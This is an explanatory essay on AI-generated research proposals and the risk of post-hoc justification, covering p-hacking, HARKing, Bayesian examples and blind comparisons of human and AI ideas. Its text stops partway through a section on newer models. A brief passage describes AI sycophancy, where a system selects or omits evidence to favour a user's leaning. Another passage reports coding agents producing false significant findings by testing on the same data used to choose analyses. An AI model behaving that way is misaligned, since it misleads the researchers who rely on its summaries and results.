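# AI-Generated Research Proposals and the Risk of Post-Hoc Justification in Science

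## What a research proposal is judged on, and what justifying a claim after the fact means

An AI-generated research proposal is a plan for a scientific study written by a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write text and code. The proposal states a question, why it matters, a method, and how to test the result. Many systems now also run the experiments and write the paper. They work as AI agents, meaning LLMs that act in steps, such as running code, reading the output and deciding what to do next. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field through June 2026, describes one system that produced complete papers for roughly $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

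Output at that rate raises the questions of whether the proposals are any good and whether AI help makes it easier to settle on a conclusion first and then collect or write the support for it, a practice called post-hoc justification. People did this long before LLMs, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from psychologists and statisticians who worried that their colleagues, and often they themselves, were doing it. Both questions matter for a proposal, which has to persuade a reader before there are any results.

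### How a system writes a proposal

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, built a generator so that they could compare its proposals with those of human experts, and they kept it simple on purpose. The topics all concerned prompting, that is, ways of wording instructions to an LLM so that it makes up fewer facts, say, or writes better code. The generator ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and worked like this:

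1. The LLM sends queries to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, choosing each query in light of what the earlier ones returned, until it has up to 120 papers. It scores each paper from 1 to 10 on relevance, on whether it reports computational experiments, and on whether it might inspire new projects.
2. The LLM writes 4,000 short "seed" ideas per topic. Its instructions include worked examples, the titles of the ideas it has already produced (with a request not to repeat them) and, half the time, ten of the top twenty papers.
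3. A smaller model converts each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program drops any idea too similar to another. About 5% survive, or some 200 out of 4,000.
4. The LLM expands each survivor into a full proposal.
5. The LLM compares each proposal with the ten most relevant papers it can find and discards it if any of them is equivalent. It also discards proposals that contradict themselves or need more labour or hardware than a typical academic lab has. This filter removes only about 1%.
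6. The proposals meet in pairs, as in a Swiss chess tournament. The LLM picks the better of each pair, the winner gets a point, and after five rounds the proposals with the most points come out on top.

The design assumes that most ideas are poor and that selection will find the few good ones, so it depends on selecting well. There are reasons to worry about both the duplicate filter and the ranking. One seed idea was titled "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting", and its nearest neighbour was "Quantum Superposition Prompting". Their similarity was 0.77, just under the cutoff of 0.8, so the program would count them as different ideas. Si and colleagues checked the ranking on 1,200 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and the LLM picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4% of the time. But those submissions were finished papers rewritten to look like proposals,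 and their authors had already done the experiments and kept what worked.

Newer generators add parts to this skeleton. Kong and colleagues list systems in which several agents debate an idea, and one that scores ideas with a model trained on 600,000 peer reviews. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, ran four agent frameworks with six LLMs and collected 37,802 ideas. They note that many current frameworks explicitly encourage novel and high-impact ideas, so it would be unsurprising if the output sounded that way. It takes more work to find out whether the ideas are in fact novel and high-impact.

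### What reviewers score

Si and colleagues asked reviewers for an overall score and for scores from 1 to 10 on four criteria similar to those AI conferences use. A "baseline" here is an existing method used for comparison.

| Criterion | What the reviewer estimates | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Whether the idea differs from existing work and brings fresh insight | A thorough search of the literature |
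| Feasibility | Whether a typical computer science PhD student could carry it out in one to two months, with ample access to commercial LLMs but little computing hardware | Reading the plan closely, then trying it |
| Expected effectiveness | How likely the method is to work well, for example to beat the baselines | Running the experiment |
| Excitement | How much the finished project would influence the field | The result, and what other researchers then do with it |

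Only novelty can be properly checked before execution, meaning before anyone carries out the proposal with real experiments or proofs. Even that check takes effort. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to existing papers to argue that a method was not new. Feasibility can be checked only in part. A careful reader can see that a plan needs hardware the lab lacks, but not that its fourth step will fail for a reason nobody thought of. Expected effectiveness and excitement are forecasts. Kong and colleagues call an idea's value "only weakly observable" when someone proposes it. The forecasts can also be systematically wrong. When Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out proposals in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the scores changed enough to reverse some rankings.

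Reviewers also often disagree with one another. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 50% by chance. On the same measure, agreement was 66.0% in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, and 71.9% for the ICLR submissions. The most likely explanation for the higher agreement is that conference reviewers can see results.

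Using an LLM judge, a language model that scores ideas or papers in place of a human reviewer, does not solve this problem. The best judge that Si and colleagues tried matched the human ranking 53.3% of the time. Those were 2024 models, but Kong and colleagues cite two recent benchmarks in which LLMs still showed a pervasive optimism bias when assessing proposals. A high score on a proposal is therefore fairly weak evidence, whether it comes from a person or an LLM.

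### P-values and false positives

After running an experiment, researchers usually use a p-value to decide whether it worked. Suppose a proposal claims that a new prompt makes an LLM better at arithmetic. A researcher gives the model the same questions with the old prompt and with the new one, and finds ten questions that it gets right with only one of the prompts. It gets nine of these right with the new prompt and one with the old. If the prompts were equally good, each of the ten questions would be a coin toss, and ten fair tosses split nine to one or more unevenly, in either direction, in 22 cases out of 1,024. The p-value is 22/1,024, or about 0.02.

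Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), writing for the American Statistical Association in *ASA Statement on Statistical Significance and P-Values*, define a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The model usually includes a "null hypothesis" that there is no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is at or below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result where no effect exists. If a researcher fixes the test in advance and the prompt has no effect, the test will produce a false positive at most 5% of the time.

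A p-value of 0.02 does not mean that the prompt has a 98% chance of being better, though people often read it that way, and it does not measure how much better the prompt is. The 5% guarantee covers only one test, chosen beforehand. Wasserstein and Lazar warn that if a researcher runs several analyses and reports only the significant ones, the reported p-values become "essentially uninterpretable".

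### P-hacking and the garden of forking paths

An analysis is one complete set of choices about data, variables, model and test, and a single question usually allows many. P-hacking is trying several of them and reporting the one that gives a significant result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how much damage this does, and later gave the practice its name. Their simulation, which Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2017), in *Psychology's Renaissance*, present again, runs 15,000 imaginary studies on null data, meaning data built so that the effect in question is absent. Each study starts with 20 observations per group, all from the same distribution. Here is what happens to the 5% rate:

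- Measuring two outcomes, and testing each of them and their average, raises it to 9.5%.
- Testing once, then again after adding ten observations per group, raises it to 7.7%.
- Running three conditions and being free to drop one raises it to 12.6%.
- Being free to control for gender, or to look for an effect that differs by gender, raises it to 11.7%.
- Doing all four raises it to 60.7%.

None of these choices would look odd in a published paper. Nelson and colleagues insist that honest people make them, and say they made them themselves for years. A researcher whose first test fails checks whether a few outliers are hiding the effect, or whether it shows up when she codes the outcome differently. When something works, she finds it easy to believe that it was the right analysis all along. Nelson and colleagues cite a survey in which about 65% of psychologists admitted leaving out an outcome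 measure when reporting a study.

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the problem can arise with only one test. Write y for the data, T for the test, and φ for the analyst's choices, such as which cases to exclude, which controls to add, and which comparison to look at. If the analyst fixes φ in advance, the test is T(y; φ). A p-hacker computes T(y; φⱼ) for many φⱼ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think researchers usually compute T(y; φ(y)), a single test chosen in light of the data.

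Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when its questions concern health care or the military. The theory predicts that context matters. A pattern found only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would one found only among women, because women might be more sensitive to context. The analyst also has to decide who counts as a Democrat on a seven-point scale and what to do with independents. Someone who makes sensible choices after looking at the data can truthfully say that she ran only one test. Her p-value is still not valid, because it describes what would happen across other data sets that might have turned up, and she would have run a different test on those. Gelman and Loken say that these forking paths matter most in small, noisy studies and do little harm where real effects are large, samples big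 and measurements precise.

### HARKing

P-hacking adjusts the analysis, while HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", adjusts the hypothesis. Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if it had come before them. The glossary of the open-science project FORRT gives a typical case: a researcher tests several subgroups, finds an effect in one, and writes an introduction that predicts an effect in that subgroup. Rubin (2017), in *When Does HARKing Hurt?*, also counts silently dropping a failed hypothesis from the paper. In a post on HARKing, Rubin compares the practice to the Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn wall, then paints targets around the holes to convince his friends that he is a good shot.

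In *The Costs of HARKing*, however, Rubin (2019) reviews the twelve potential costs that Kerr listed and finds the case for them misconceived or unproven. He has a point, since a hypothesis does not become false because someone thought of it late. But choosing a conclusion to fit the data weakens the evidence for it, and a reader who doesn't know how many other hypotheses the data could have produced will overestimate that evidence.

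### Exploration, tests and preregistration

Researchers can still look at data without a hypothesis. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines for experimental research on algorithms, distinguishes exploratory research, which looks for questions, from confirmatory research, which tests an answer. An exploratory study might ask how well an optimization method does in a new application. A confirmatory study might test the prediction that, on benchmarks where early stopping has worked before, stopping the method's runs early will save trials without hurting performance. Eimer and colleagues warn against the hypothesis "our method outperforms all baselines" because it is too vague to test. A researcher has to specify where, how and why the method should do better.

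Exploration turns into post-hoc justification when the researcher presents it as a test. Si and colleagues avoided this when choosing how many tournament rounds their generator should use to rank proposals. They tried every number from one to six and measured the gap in review scores between the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked conference papers. The gaps were 0.56, 0.90, 0.97, 0.95, 1.73 and 1.30, and they picked five rounds because 1.73 was the largest. Selecting the largest gap probably makes the ranker look a little better than it is, but they reported all six numbers and how they chose, so readers can take this into account.

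Preregistration makes this sort of openness routine. The researcher records the hypothesis and the planned analysis, with a time stamp, before seeing the results. In response to the common complaint that this stifles discovery, Nelson and colleagues write that preregistrations "do not tie researchers' hands, but merely uncover readers' eyes". Researchers can still explore as much as they like, and readers can tell which p-values came from the plan and treat everything else as a lead to follow up.

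### Where a chosen conclusion can enter

A project that involves AI offers three openings for post-hoc justification: the proposal's rationale, the choice of analysis, and the verdict.

After-the-fact justification is easiest to overlook in the rationale, because nobody has touched any data yet. The template that Si and colleagues gave to both their human writers and their LLM has a "motivation" field, where the writer must explain why the new method would beat the baselines. In another field, the writer must show an example where the baseline fails and one where the new method succeeds, with the expected output, before anyone has run either. The template has no field for why the method might fail. In the short seed ideas, the title, which usually names the method, comes before the problem and the motivation. An LLM writes from beginning to end, so it often names its solution before giving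 a reason to want one. Many human researchers also start from a hunch, and a hunch can be right. But a fluent rationale written because the template required one is little evidence of whether the method works.

P-hacking and forking paths operate through the choice of analysis, and an agent that can write and run code in minutes can try a great many analyses. The template's last field, the fallback plan, suggests that if the method misses its targets, the researchers might "just turn the project into an analysis paper instead". That is fine if the paper reports that the method failed, but presenting whatever turned up along the way as what the study set out to test is HARKing.

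The verdict is the stated answer to the research question, separate from the numerical estimates behind it. If the new arithmetic prompt had won eight of the ten questions instead of nine, the p-value would be 0.11. One writer could then report a promising trend and another no evidence of improvement, using the same numbers and the same analysis.

When an AI system is used, the preference behind the choice may come from the person instructing it. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim et al., 2026) reviewed 70 papers on it and surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom agreed that it is a significant problem in current systems, though they differed over which behaviours count. The crude form is giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees. A subtler form, which matters more for research, is choosing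 evidence or leaving out alternatives in a way that favours the user's leaning without endorsing it. A scientist who mentions in passing which result she expects could get a one-sided literature summary and never notice. Of the 70 papers, 44 dealt with the crude form and only 16 with the subtle one.

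## Why evidence is weaker when the conclusion was chosen first

A one-sided literature summary misleads even when every paper in it is real and every sentence about those papers is true, because its writer decided what to leave out. Readers who know how the writer chose can work out how much the summary is worth. Otherwise they have to guess, and their assessment of the evidence depends heavily on that guess.

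### The bottom line

In *The Bottom Line* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI risk, illustrates the problem with an imagined auction of two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Some signs are weak evidence of the diamond, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The owner of box B hires a "clever arguer", who writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and none that favours A. A curious inquirer instead lists the signs on both boxes, weighs them, and only then writes that B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond.

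The two sheets might look much alike, but the inquirer would have written a different number if the signs had been different. The arguer would have written the same line whatever the signs were, because it depends only on which owner paid more. That line is therefore evidence about the owners' bids and perhaps nothing else. Across a thousand such auctions, the diamond is in box B in some fixed share of the cases where the arguer wrote "B", and better arguments higher up the page don't change that share.

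A reader can still learn from the arguer's sheet, because the box does have a blue stamp. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* page defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky advises readers to update on the fact that the speaker presented this evidence, taking into account how the speaker chooses what to say.

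His example is a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Yudkowsky points out that the probability of a heads-biased coin could now be almost anything. Here are three possible speakers:

- A speaker who picked flips 4, 6 and 9 before tossing has given three honest observations. Each head doubles the odds, so they go to 8 to 1, or 89%.
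- A speaker who lists every head has also revealed seven tails. The odds are 1 to 16, or 6%.
- A speaker who wants people to believe in the heads bias names three heads whenever the coin gives at least three. A heads-biased coin does so 99.7% of the time and a tails-biased one 70% of the time, so the probability is only 59%.

A researcher who tries many analyses and reports a significant one is doing what the last speaker does.

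Yudkowsky also warns against using this reasoning as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Someone annoyed by an opposing argument probably already knows the best points on her own side. Hearing the argument gives her no reason to expect more points in her favour, so she still has to consider the uncomfortable facts.

In *Against the Bottom Line*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant raises a decent objection to the fable. He says that he always has the conclusion written before he argues, since an argument without a direction goes nowhere, and that the bias enters afterwards, when he stops checking too early because he likes the answer. That seems right as a description of how people think, and scientists also state a hypothesis before they test it. But a researcher who will report a failure if the experiment fails has not yet settled on a conclusion. Many cases fall between a fixed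 conclusion and an open one. A commenter on *The Bottom Line* describes a conclusion "pencilled in" at 65 that the evidence moves only to 55, when an unbiased inquiry would have reached 45.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true before anyone tests it. The test has 80% power, so it detects a real effect 80% of the time, and when there is no effect it gives a false positive 5% of the time. A researcher plans one test, runs it and gets a significant result.

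Out of 1,000 such hypotheses, 100 are true, and 80 of those give a significant result. The other 900 are false, and 45 of them give one anyway. So 80 of the 125 significant results are correct, which is 64%. With π for the prior probability, β for power and α for the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(true | significant) = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 0.64.

Now suppose the researcher tries 20 independent analyses, only one of which can detect the effect, and reports any that comes out significant. Twenty failures in a row would leave her with nothing to report. If the hypothesis is true, this happens with probability 0.2 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 7.5%, so she finds something 92.5% of the time. If the hypothesis is false, it happens with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so she finds something 64% of the time. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, about 92 true ones and 577 false ones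 now produce a publishable result:

P(true | something significant) = 92 / (92 + 577) ≈ 0.14.

The paper could be word for word the same in both cases. Almost all of the drop comes from false hypotheses, which now succeed 64% of the time instead of 5%. Giving all twenty analyses 80% power raises the probability that the hypothesis is true only from 14% to 15%.

Full disclosure can lower the reader's confidence further. Suppose the researcher shows all twenty results, exactly one is significant, and nobody can tell which analysis could have detected a real effect. That pattern occurs about 38% of the time whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the reader's estimate that it is true should stay at 10%.

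Real analyses of one dataset overlap, of course. Two that differ only in how they treat a few outliers will usually agree, so trying both gives little extra chance of a fluke. Gabriel Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* (2026), suggests counting the number of effectively independent analyses, though he admits that this requires knowing the correlations. As an approximation, the example then looks like this:

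| Effectively independent analyses | If one can detect the effect | If all can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 48% | 52% |
| 5 | 29% | 33% |
| 10 | 19% | 22% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% |

Twenty near-copies belong close to the top row, but there is some evidence that real analyses differ more than that. Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres (2026) had an AI pipeline run 5,793 analyses on about 100 economics papers. *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, dyb's blog summary of their working paper of the same name, reports that the correlation between neighbouring analyses was only about 0.15 and that they put the effective number at 85% of the raw count. Twenty analyses would then count as seventeen, and the 14% would become 15%. I would not rely too heavily on this figure, because comparing neighbours in a list may miss luck that all the analyses share because they use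 the same sample.

Economists usually add robustness checks, which repeat the analysis with slightly different choices. If the main result came from a lucky sample, several of these checks will probably pass for the same reason, so passing them is weaker evidence for the result.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have an older version of this dispute. A theory predicts data if its author proposed it before seeing them, and accommodates data if its author built it to fit them.

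John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), thought the special merit of prediction was imaginary. On this view, how well data support a theory depends on the theory and the data, not on when someone thought of the theory. For example, astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's general relativity gave the right amount in 1915, and physicists took this as strong evidence although the data were half a century old.

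The worked example partly supports Keynes. If a researcher wrote down in advance that she would run twenty analyses and report any significant one, her result would still have only a 14% chance of being true. Preregistration would help only because readers would know she had run twenty analyses.

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. The search through twenty analyses is not a severe test, because a false hypothesis passes it 64% of the time. A test can be severe even if the claim wasn't predicted in advance. In one of Mayo's earlier examples, a teacher calculates a class's average exam score. The claim comes straight from the data, but it is still well tested, because adding up the scores and dividing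 could hardly have given a badly wrong answer.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober's *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) argues that successful prediction can be evidence that a theorist avoided overfitting. A model overfits when it captures the accidents of one dataset along with the real pattern. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through ten points whatever process produced them, and will often miss the eleventh badly. Hitchcock and Sober compare a predictor, who builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, with an accommodator, who fits all of it at once. The predictor can't have fitted accidents in data she hadn't seen, so her success is evidence of a sound method when readers don't know how either theory was built. It adds nothing if readers do know, and can see that the accommodator properly penalised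 needless complexity. The accommodator may then even have the better theory, since she had more data to work with.

Rubin's defence of HARKing is close to Keynes's view. He distinguishes between hypotheses that researchers construct from their results and hypotheses that they find in older literature after seeing the results. Nobody could have tailored a hypothesis published in 1990 to data from 2026. Rubin adds that reviewers can judge a theory's logic without knowing when the author thought of it, and that public data and materials let others check the rest.

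The researcher still chose which hypothesis to retrieve. As in Gelman and Loken's maths-test example, a researcher can probably find a respectable citation for either result if the literature is rich enough. Reviewers can examine only the explanation in the paper, not the ones the researcher would have given for other results.

Hitchcock and Sober's argument explains how Rubin can be right that forming a hypothesis after seeing the results does not in itself weaken the evidence, while his critics are right about most published papers. Whether the hypothesis came before or after the results matters to a reader mainly as a clue to how much searching the researchers did, and an ordinary paper gives few other clues.

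### When the order does no harm

A mathematical proof is the clearest exception. One commenter on *The Bottom Line* asks whether there is any format a clever arguer can't sabotage, and another suggests machine-verifiable proof, while noting how much work it takes. A proof checker applies the same rules to every line, whether the proof came from the first attempt or the millionth. In the terms of the worked example, α is practically zero, and it stays tiny even after an enormous number of attempts. An AI-generated proof can therefore stand however the system found it. Selection still affects which theorems people hear about, and someone has to check that the formal statement matches its description in the surrounding prose.

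The usual remedy for forking paths in empirical work is to test on fresh data that played no part in the choice of analysis. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) let AI agents choose analyses on simulated datasets, then re-ran the finished code on new ones. When the original data contained no real effects, the agents still reported something significant nearly every time. On new datasets without effects, the same code gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about what a 5% test should give. So the agents had written valid tests, and the false findings came from running those tests on the same data used to choose them.

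Fresh data can make the evidence much stronger. Suppose the researcher in the worked example picked her reported result at random from the significant ones. If she repeats that exact analysis on a new sample and again gets a significant result, the probability rises from 14% to about 60%, nearly what a single planned test would have given.

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes a system that logs each agent's search and evaluates the methods it finds on data held back until the search is over. This protection weakens with reuse, because if a method fails on the held-back data and the researcher sends the agent to find another, those data have become part of the search.

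### What cheap AI labour changes

The obvious change with AI is the number of analyses researchers can run. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) distinguishes between drawing new estimates, for instance by repeating an experiment until it works, and reworking existing data, which gets harder as the reported result moves away from the original one. AI agents mostly make reworking data easier. New patients and survey respondents cost about what they did before. In machine learning, where an experiment is often a computer run, both are getting easier.

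Fishman and Sekeres's pipeline reproduced a paper's baseline analysis in 14 minutes, while the fastest human reanalysis they used for comparison took 40 hours. That is about 170 times faster, although the figure rests on one timing with one company's models. At that rate, a researcher could run more than three thousand analyses in the time twenty used to take.

AI also makes a plausible rationale easier to produce, and this may matter just as much. In the example of the twenty analyses, suppose the researcher picked at random among her significant results, and readers can tell that the one she reported came from the analysis capable of detecting the effect. The probability then returns to 64%, because the other nineteen no longer matter. A good rationale is supposed to give readers this knowledge by explaining why this outcome, in this group and with these controls, was the right place to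 look. When a convincing rationale took weeks of thought, a researcher could not easily produce one for whichever analysis happened to work. An LLM can draft all twenty in minutes, so a persuasive introduction is now much weaker evidence that the analysis was the right one. Briggs, in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* (2026), expects more papers that have coherent theory and compelling results but overfit their data.

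Sekeres models this problem for an editor who publishes a paper if the probability that its hypothesis is true exceeds some threshold. If publishing a false claim does four times as much harm as publishing a true one does good, for example, the threshold is 80%. The author runs as many tests as she can and submits the favourable ones.

Suppose the journal asks for three significant tests, all with the power and false-positive rate used above. If three tests drawn at random are all significant, the hypothesis has a 99.8% probability of being true. If the author found the three among 20 independent tests, the probability is about 60%, and among 100, about 11%. As the number of tests grows, the probability approaches the prior. An editor can correct for this by requiring a fixed share of all tests to be significant, but only if she knows how many the author ran.

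Cutting the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5% reduces false positives for a given number of tests, but an author who runs 200 tests at the new threshold is about as likely to get a fluke as one who runs 20 at the old one. As dyb reports, Fishman and Sekeres prove that tightening the threshold works less well than requiring authors to disclose more passing tests. But that requirement soon becomes impractical. To keep false findings at 5% of accepted papers, a journal that used to expect 50 checks would need about 7,000. Fishman and Sekeres use this figure to argue that journals should audit the whole set of analyses an author could reasonably have run instead of counting checks.

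In Sekeres's version, the editor picks tests at random from a list that the author fixed before seeing any results. One favourable test then brings the probability back to 64%, and two bring it to 97% if they are independent. Cheap AI labour makes this audit easier, because the editor can use the same agents to run it.

The list of tests has to be honest, and the author still chooses which hypothesis to submit. Suppose the editor runs all 20 tests on the list and accepts any hypothesis that passes at least five. A false hypothesis then has about a 1 in 390 chance of being accepted. An author who screens 1,000 independent false hypotheses before submitting has a 92% chance of finding at least one that passes. Sekeres has no general solution, and I don't see an easy one, short of registering hypotheses before anyone tests them.

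Readers who can't judge the search from the paper may rely on its author's reputation instead. In the model in *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), writing becomes easier than checking, and readers respond by trusting authors with high reputations, ignoring those with low ones, and checking only papers by those in between.

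## Blind ratings of AI and human proposals

In blind review, the reviewer doesn't know who or what wrote a proposal, so reputation can't affect the judgement. In 2024, Si and colleagues used blind review for the first direct comparison of research ideas from expert researchers and an LLM, and their reviewers judged the LLM's ideas more novel. Most later work on the subject builds on that result.

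### The 2024 experiment

Si and colleagues recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that gets computers to handle human language, through Slack channels, Twitter and a conference. Forty-nine of them, mostly PhD students, each wrote one idea within ten days for $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best. Seventy-nine, including 24 of the writers, reviewed ideas for $25 a review. Of these reviewers, 72 had already reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. Each review took 32 minutes on average.

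The ideas covered seven topics within prompting research: bias, coding, safety, multilinguality, factuality, maths and uncertainty. Each writer chose a topic and the generator produced an idea on the same one, so neither side could win by picking more exciting topics. There were three groups of 49 ideas:

- Human ideas.
- AI ideas that the generator itself ranked highest.
- AI ideas that Chenglei Si, the first author, picked by hand from the generator's output, to estimate what better selection could achieve. Seventeen ideas appeared in both AI groups.

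An LLM rewrote every proposal in the same style and format, and Si checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Two to four people reviewed each idea. Their 298 reviews gave these average scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Human | AI | AI, picked by hand |
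|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Si and colleagues tested these differences in three ways, because reviews of the same idea are not independent and some reviewers are more generous than others. The first test treated each review as a data point, and the second treated each idea as one. Both used Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than the scatter in the scores would explain. The third calculated the gap between each reviewer's average scores for AI and human ideas, then tested whether these gaps were above zero on average. All three included a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for statistical significance to account for several comparisons.

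Both AI groups scored significantly higher on novelty than the human ideas in all three tests. The AI ideas selected by the generator also scored significantly higher on excitement in two tests, but not when each idea counted once (p = 0.08). Only the hand-picked AI group had a significantly higher overall score, again in two of the three tests. Feasibility and expected effectiveness did not differ significantly in any test.

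Running three tests protects against a badly chosen test, but because all three use the same reviews, it does not protect against an unlucky sample. Si and colleagues also disclosed that two of the three authors had predicted no difference and that Si had predicted the AI would win.

The novelty gap is real but moderate. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI idea would score higher on novelty than a randomly chosen human one about two times in three. The feasibility result is much less certain. The 95% interval for the difference runs from AI ideas scoring about 0.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two groups are equally feasible.

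The reviewers' comments suggest that feasibility was a problem for the AI proposals. One called for fine-tuning BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, although the generator's instructions had asked for feasible projects. Another used a dataset of plain statements as if it contained questions and answers. Many were vague about how to implement their ideas in code. Reviewers found the human ideas better grounded but often incremental, and one wrote that a human idea wasn't groundbreaking "but it will probably work".

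Such faults did little to lower a proposal's overall score, which had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility.

### Were the human ideas any good?

The most common complaint about the study is that it compared the AI's best ideas with the experts' ordinary ones. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the AI side used extensive sampling and retrieval while each person contributed a single idea. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with theirs on the spot. The writers spent an average of 5.5 hours on the task and typically placed the result in the top 43% of their own past ideas, near the middle.

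But the AI's advantage from selection was probably smaller than it sounds. Only about one seed idea in twenty was distinct, and the share of new ones fell as the generator went on, so most of the extra sampling produced repeats. The ranking was also poor. On the study's own ideas, the generator's ranker agreed with the human reviewers barely more often than chance, and GPT-4o did no better than chance. The reviewer from The AI Scientist, an early system for automating whole research projects, did worse than chance, agreeing 43.3% of the time. Si's hand-picking raised the overall score by half a point but novelty by only 0.17.

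The weakness of the human ideas is harder to dismiss, because an expert's best idea of the year could easily be better than one she invented for $300 in an afternoon. Si and colleagues accept this, and in July 2024 they generated AI ideas on 23 topics and preregistered a plan to compare them with papers accepted at EMNLP, a leading NLP conference. That comparison would favor the human ideas, because accepted papers have already held up in experiments and passed peer review.

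Other researchers have used much weaker human baselines. For *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, seven PhD students wrote 148 ideas for leaders of research groups in physics-related fields. They had ten minutes for each idea and no internet. The researchers call this baseline a sanity check, which seems fair, but beating it would be little evidence of how AI compares with a scientist who has thought about a problem for months.

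### How well can experts judge an idea on paper?

Reviewers in the 2024 study agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance, so their scores are a poor guide to whether a particular idea is good.

The ratings can still support a comparison between groups. Random disagreement averages out over 49 ideas and, if anything, makes a real difference harder to detect. Errors that reviewers share are more worrying because adding reviewers doesn't average them out. For example, reviewers might all mistake unfamiliar wording for an unfamiliar idea. Rewriting proposals in one style does not change the names of the methods. In one pair that Si and colleagues sampled at random, the AI idea, "Linguistic Pivot Constellation", had an average overall score of 6.7, while the human idea, about translating with long prompts, scored 4. The AI ideas were also longer, at about 1,190 words compared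 with 900.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) offers tentative evidence that novelty scores can mislead, although its scores came from an LLM, not experts. Among 100 AI-generated ideas written with access to the literature, those the LLM judged more novel were less likely to resemble influential papers published later (a correlation of −0.29). This result is ambiguous, since a truly original idea might also match nothing published in the next 30 months.

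Experts seem to do better when the question is narrower. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took human-written ICLR submissions, removed the results, and asked 12 machine learning researchers whether each planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. Each of the 327 proposals was judged by one researcher. The reported percentages imply that these verdicts matched those of the original reviewers, who had seen the full papers, on about 260 proposals, or 80%, compared with about 56% expected by chance. The researchers were strict, rejecting about 50 of the 119 proposals that the original reviewers had considered sound. The sample left out borderline cases and those where the original reviewers disagreed, so 80% is probably too high for proposals in general. Still, it suggests that experts can often spot a flawed experimental design from a proposal alone, even if they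 can't tell whether the idea is new or will work.

The idea a project ends up with also differs from the one proposed, because researchers run an experiment, find out what was wrong and change the plan. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) took 26 ideas that researchers had carried out and compared each with an untested rewrite. A judge who read only the text preferred the untested version in ten cases.

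To address these doubts, Si and colleagues had researchers carry out the ideas. The rankings on many measures then flipped in favour of the human ideas.

### Newer models

The generator in the 2024 study ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind the models of late 2026. The best evidence on how much difference the model makes comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*. They gave 24 AI systems the titles and abstracts from a published paper's reference list and asked for a new method. A group of 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 blind comparisons, choosing between two proposals each time. Chen and colleagues converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

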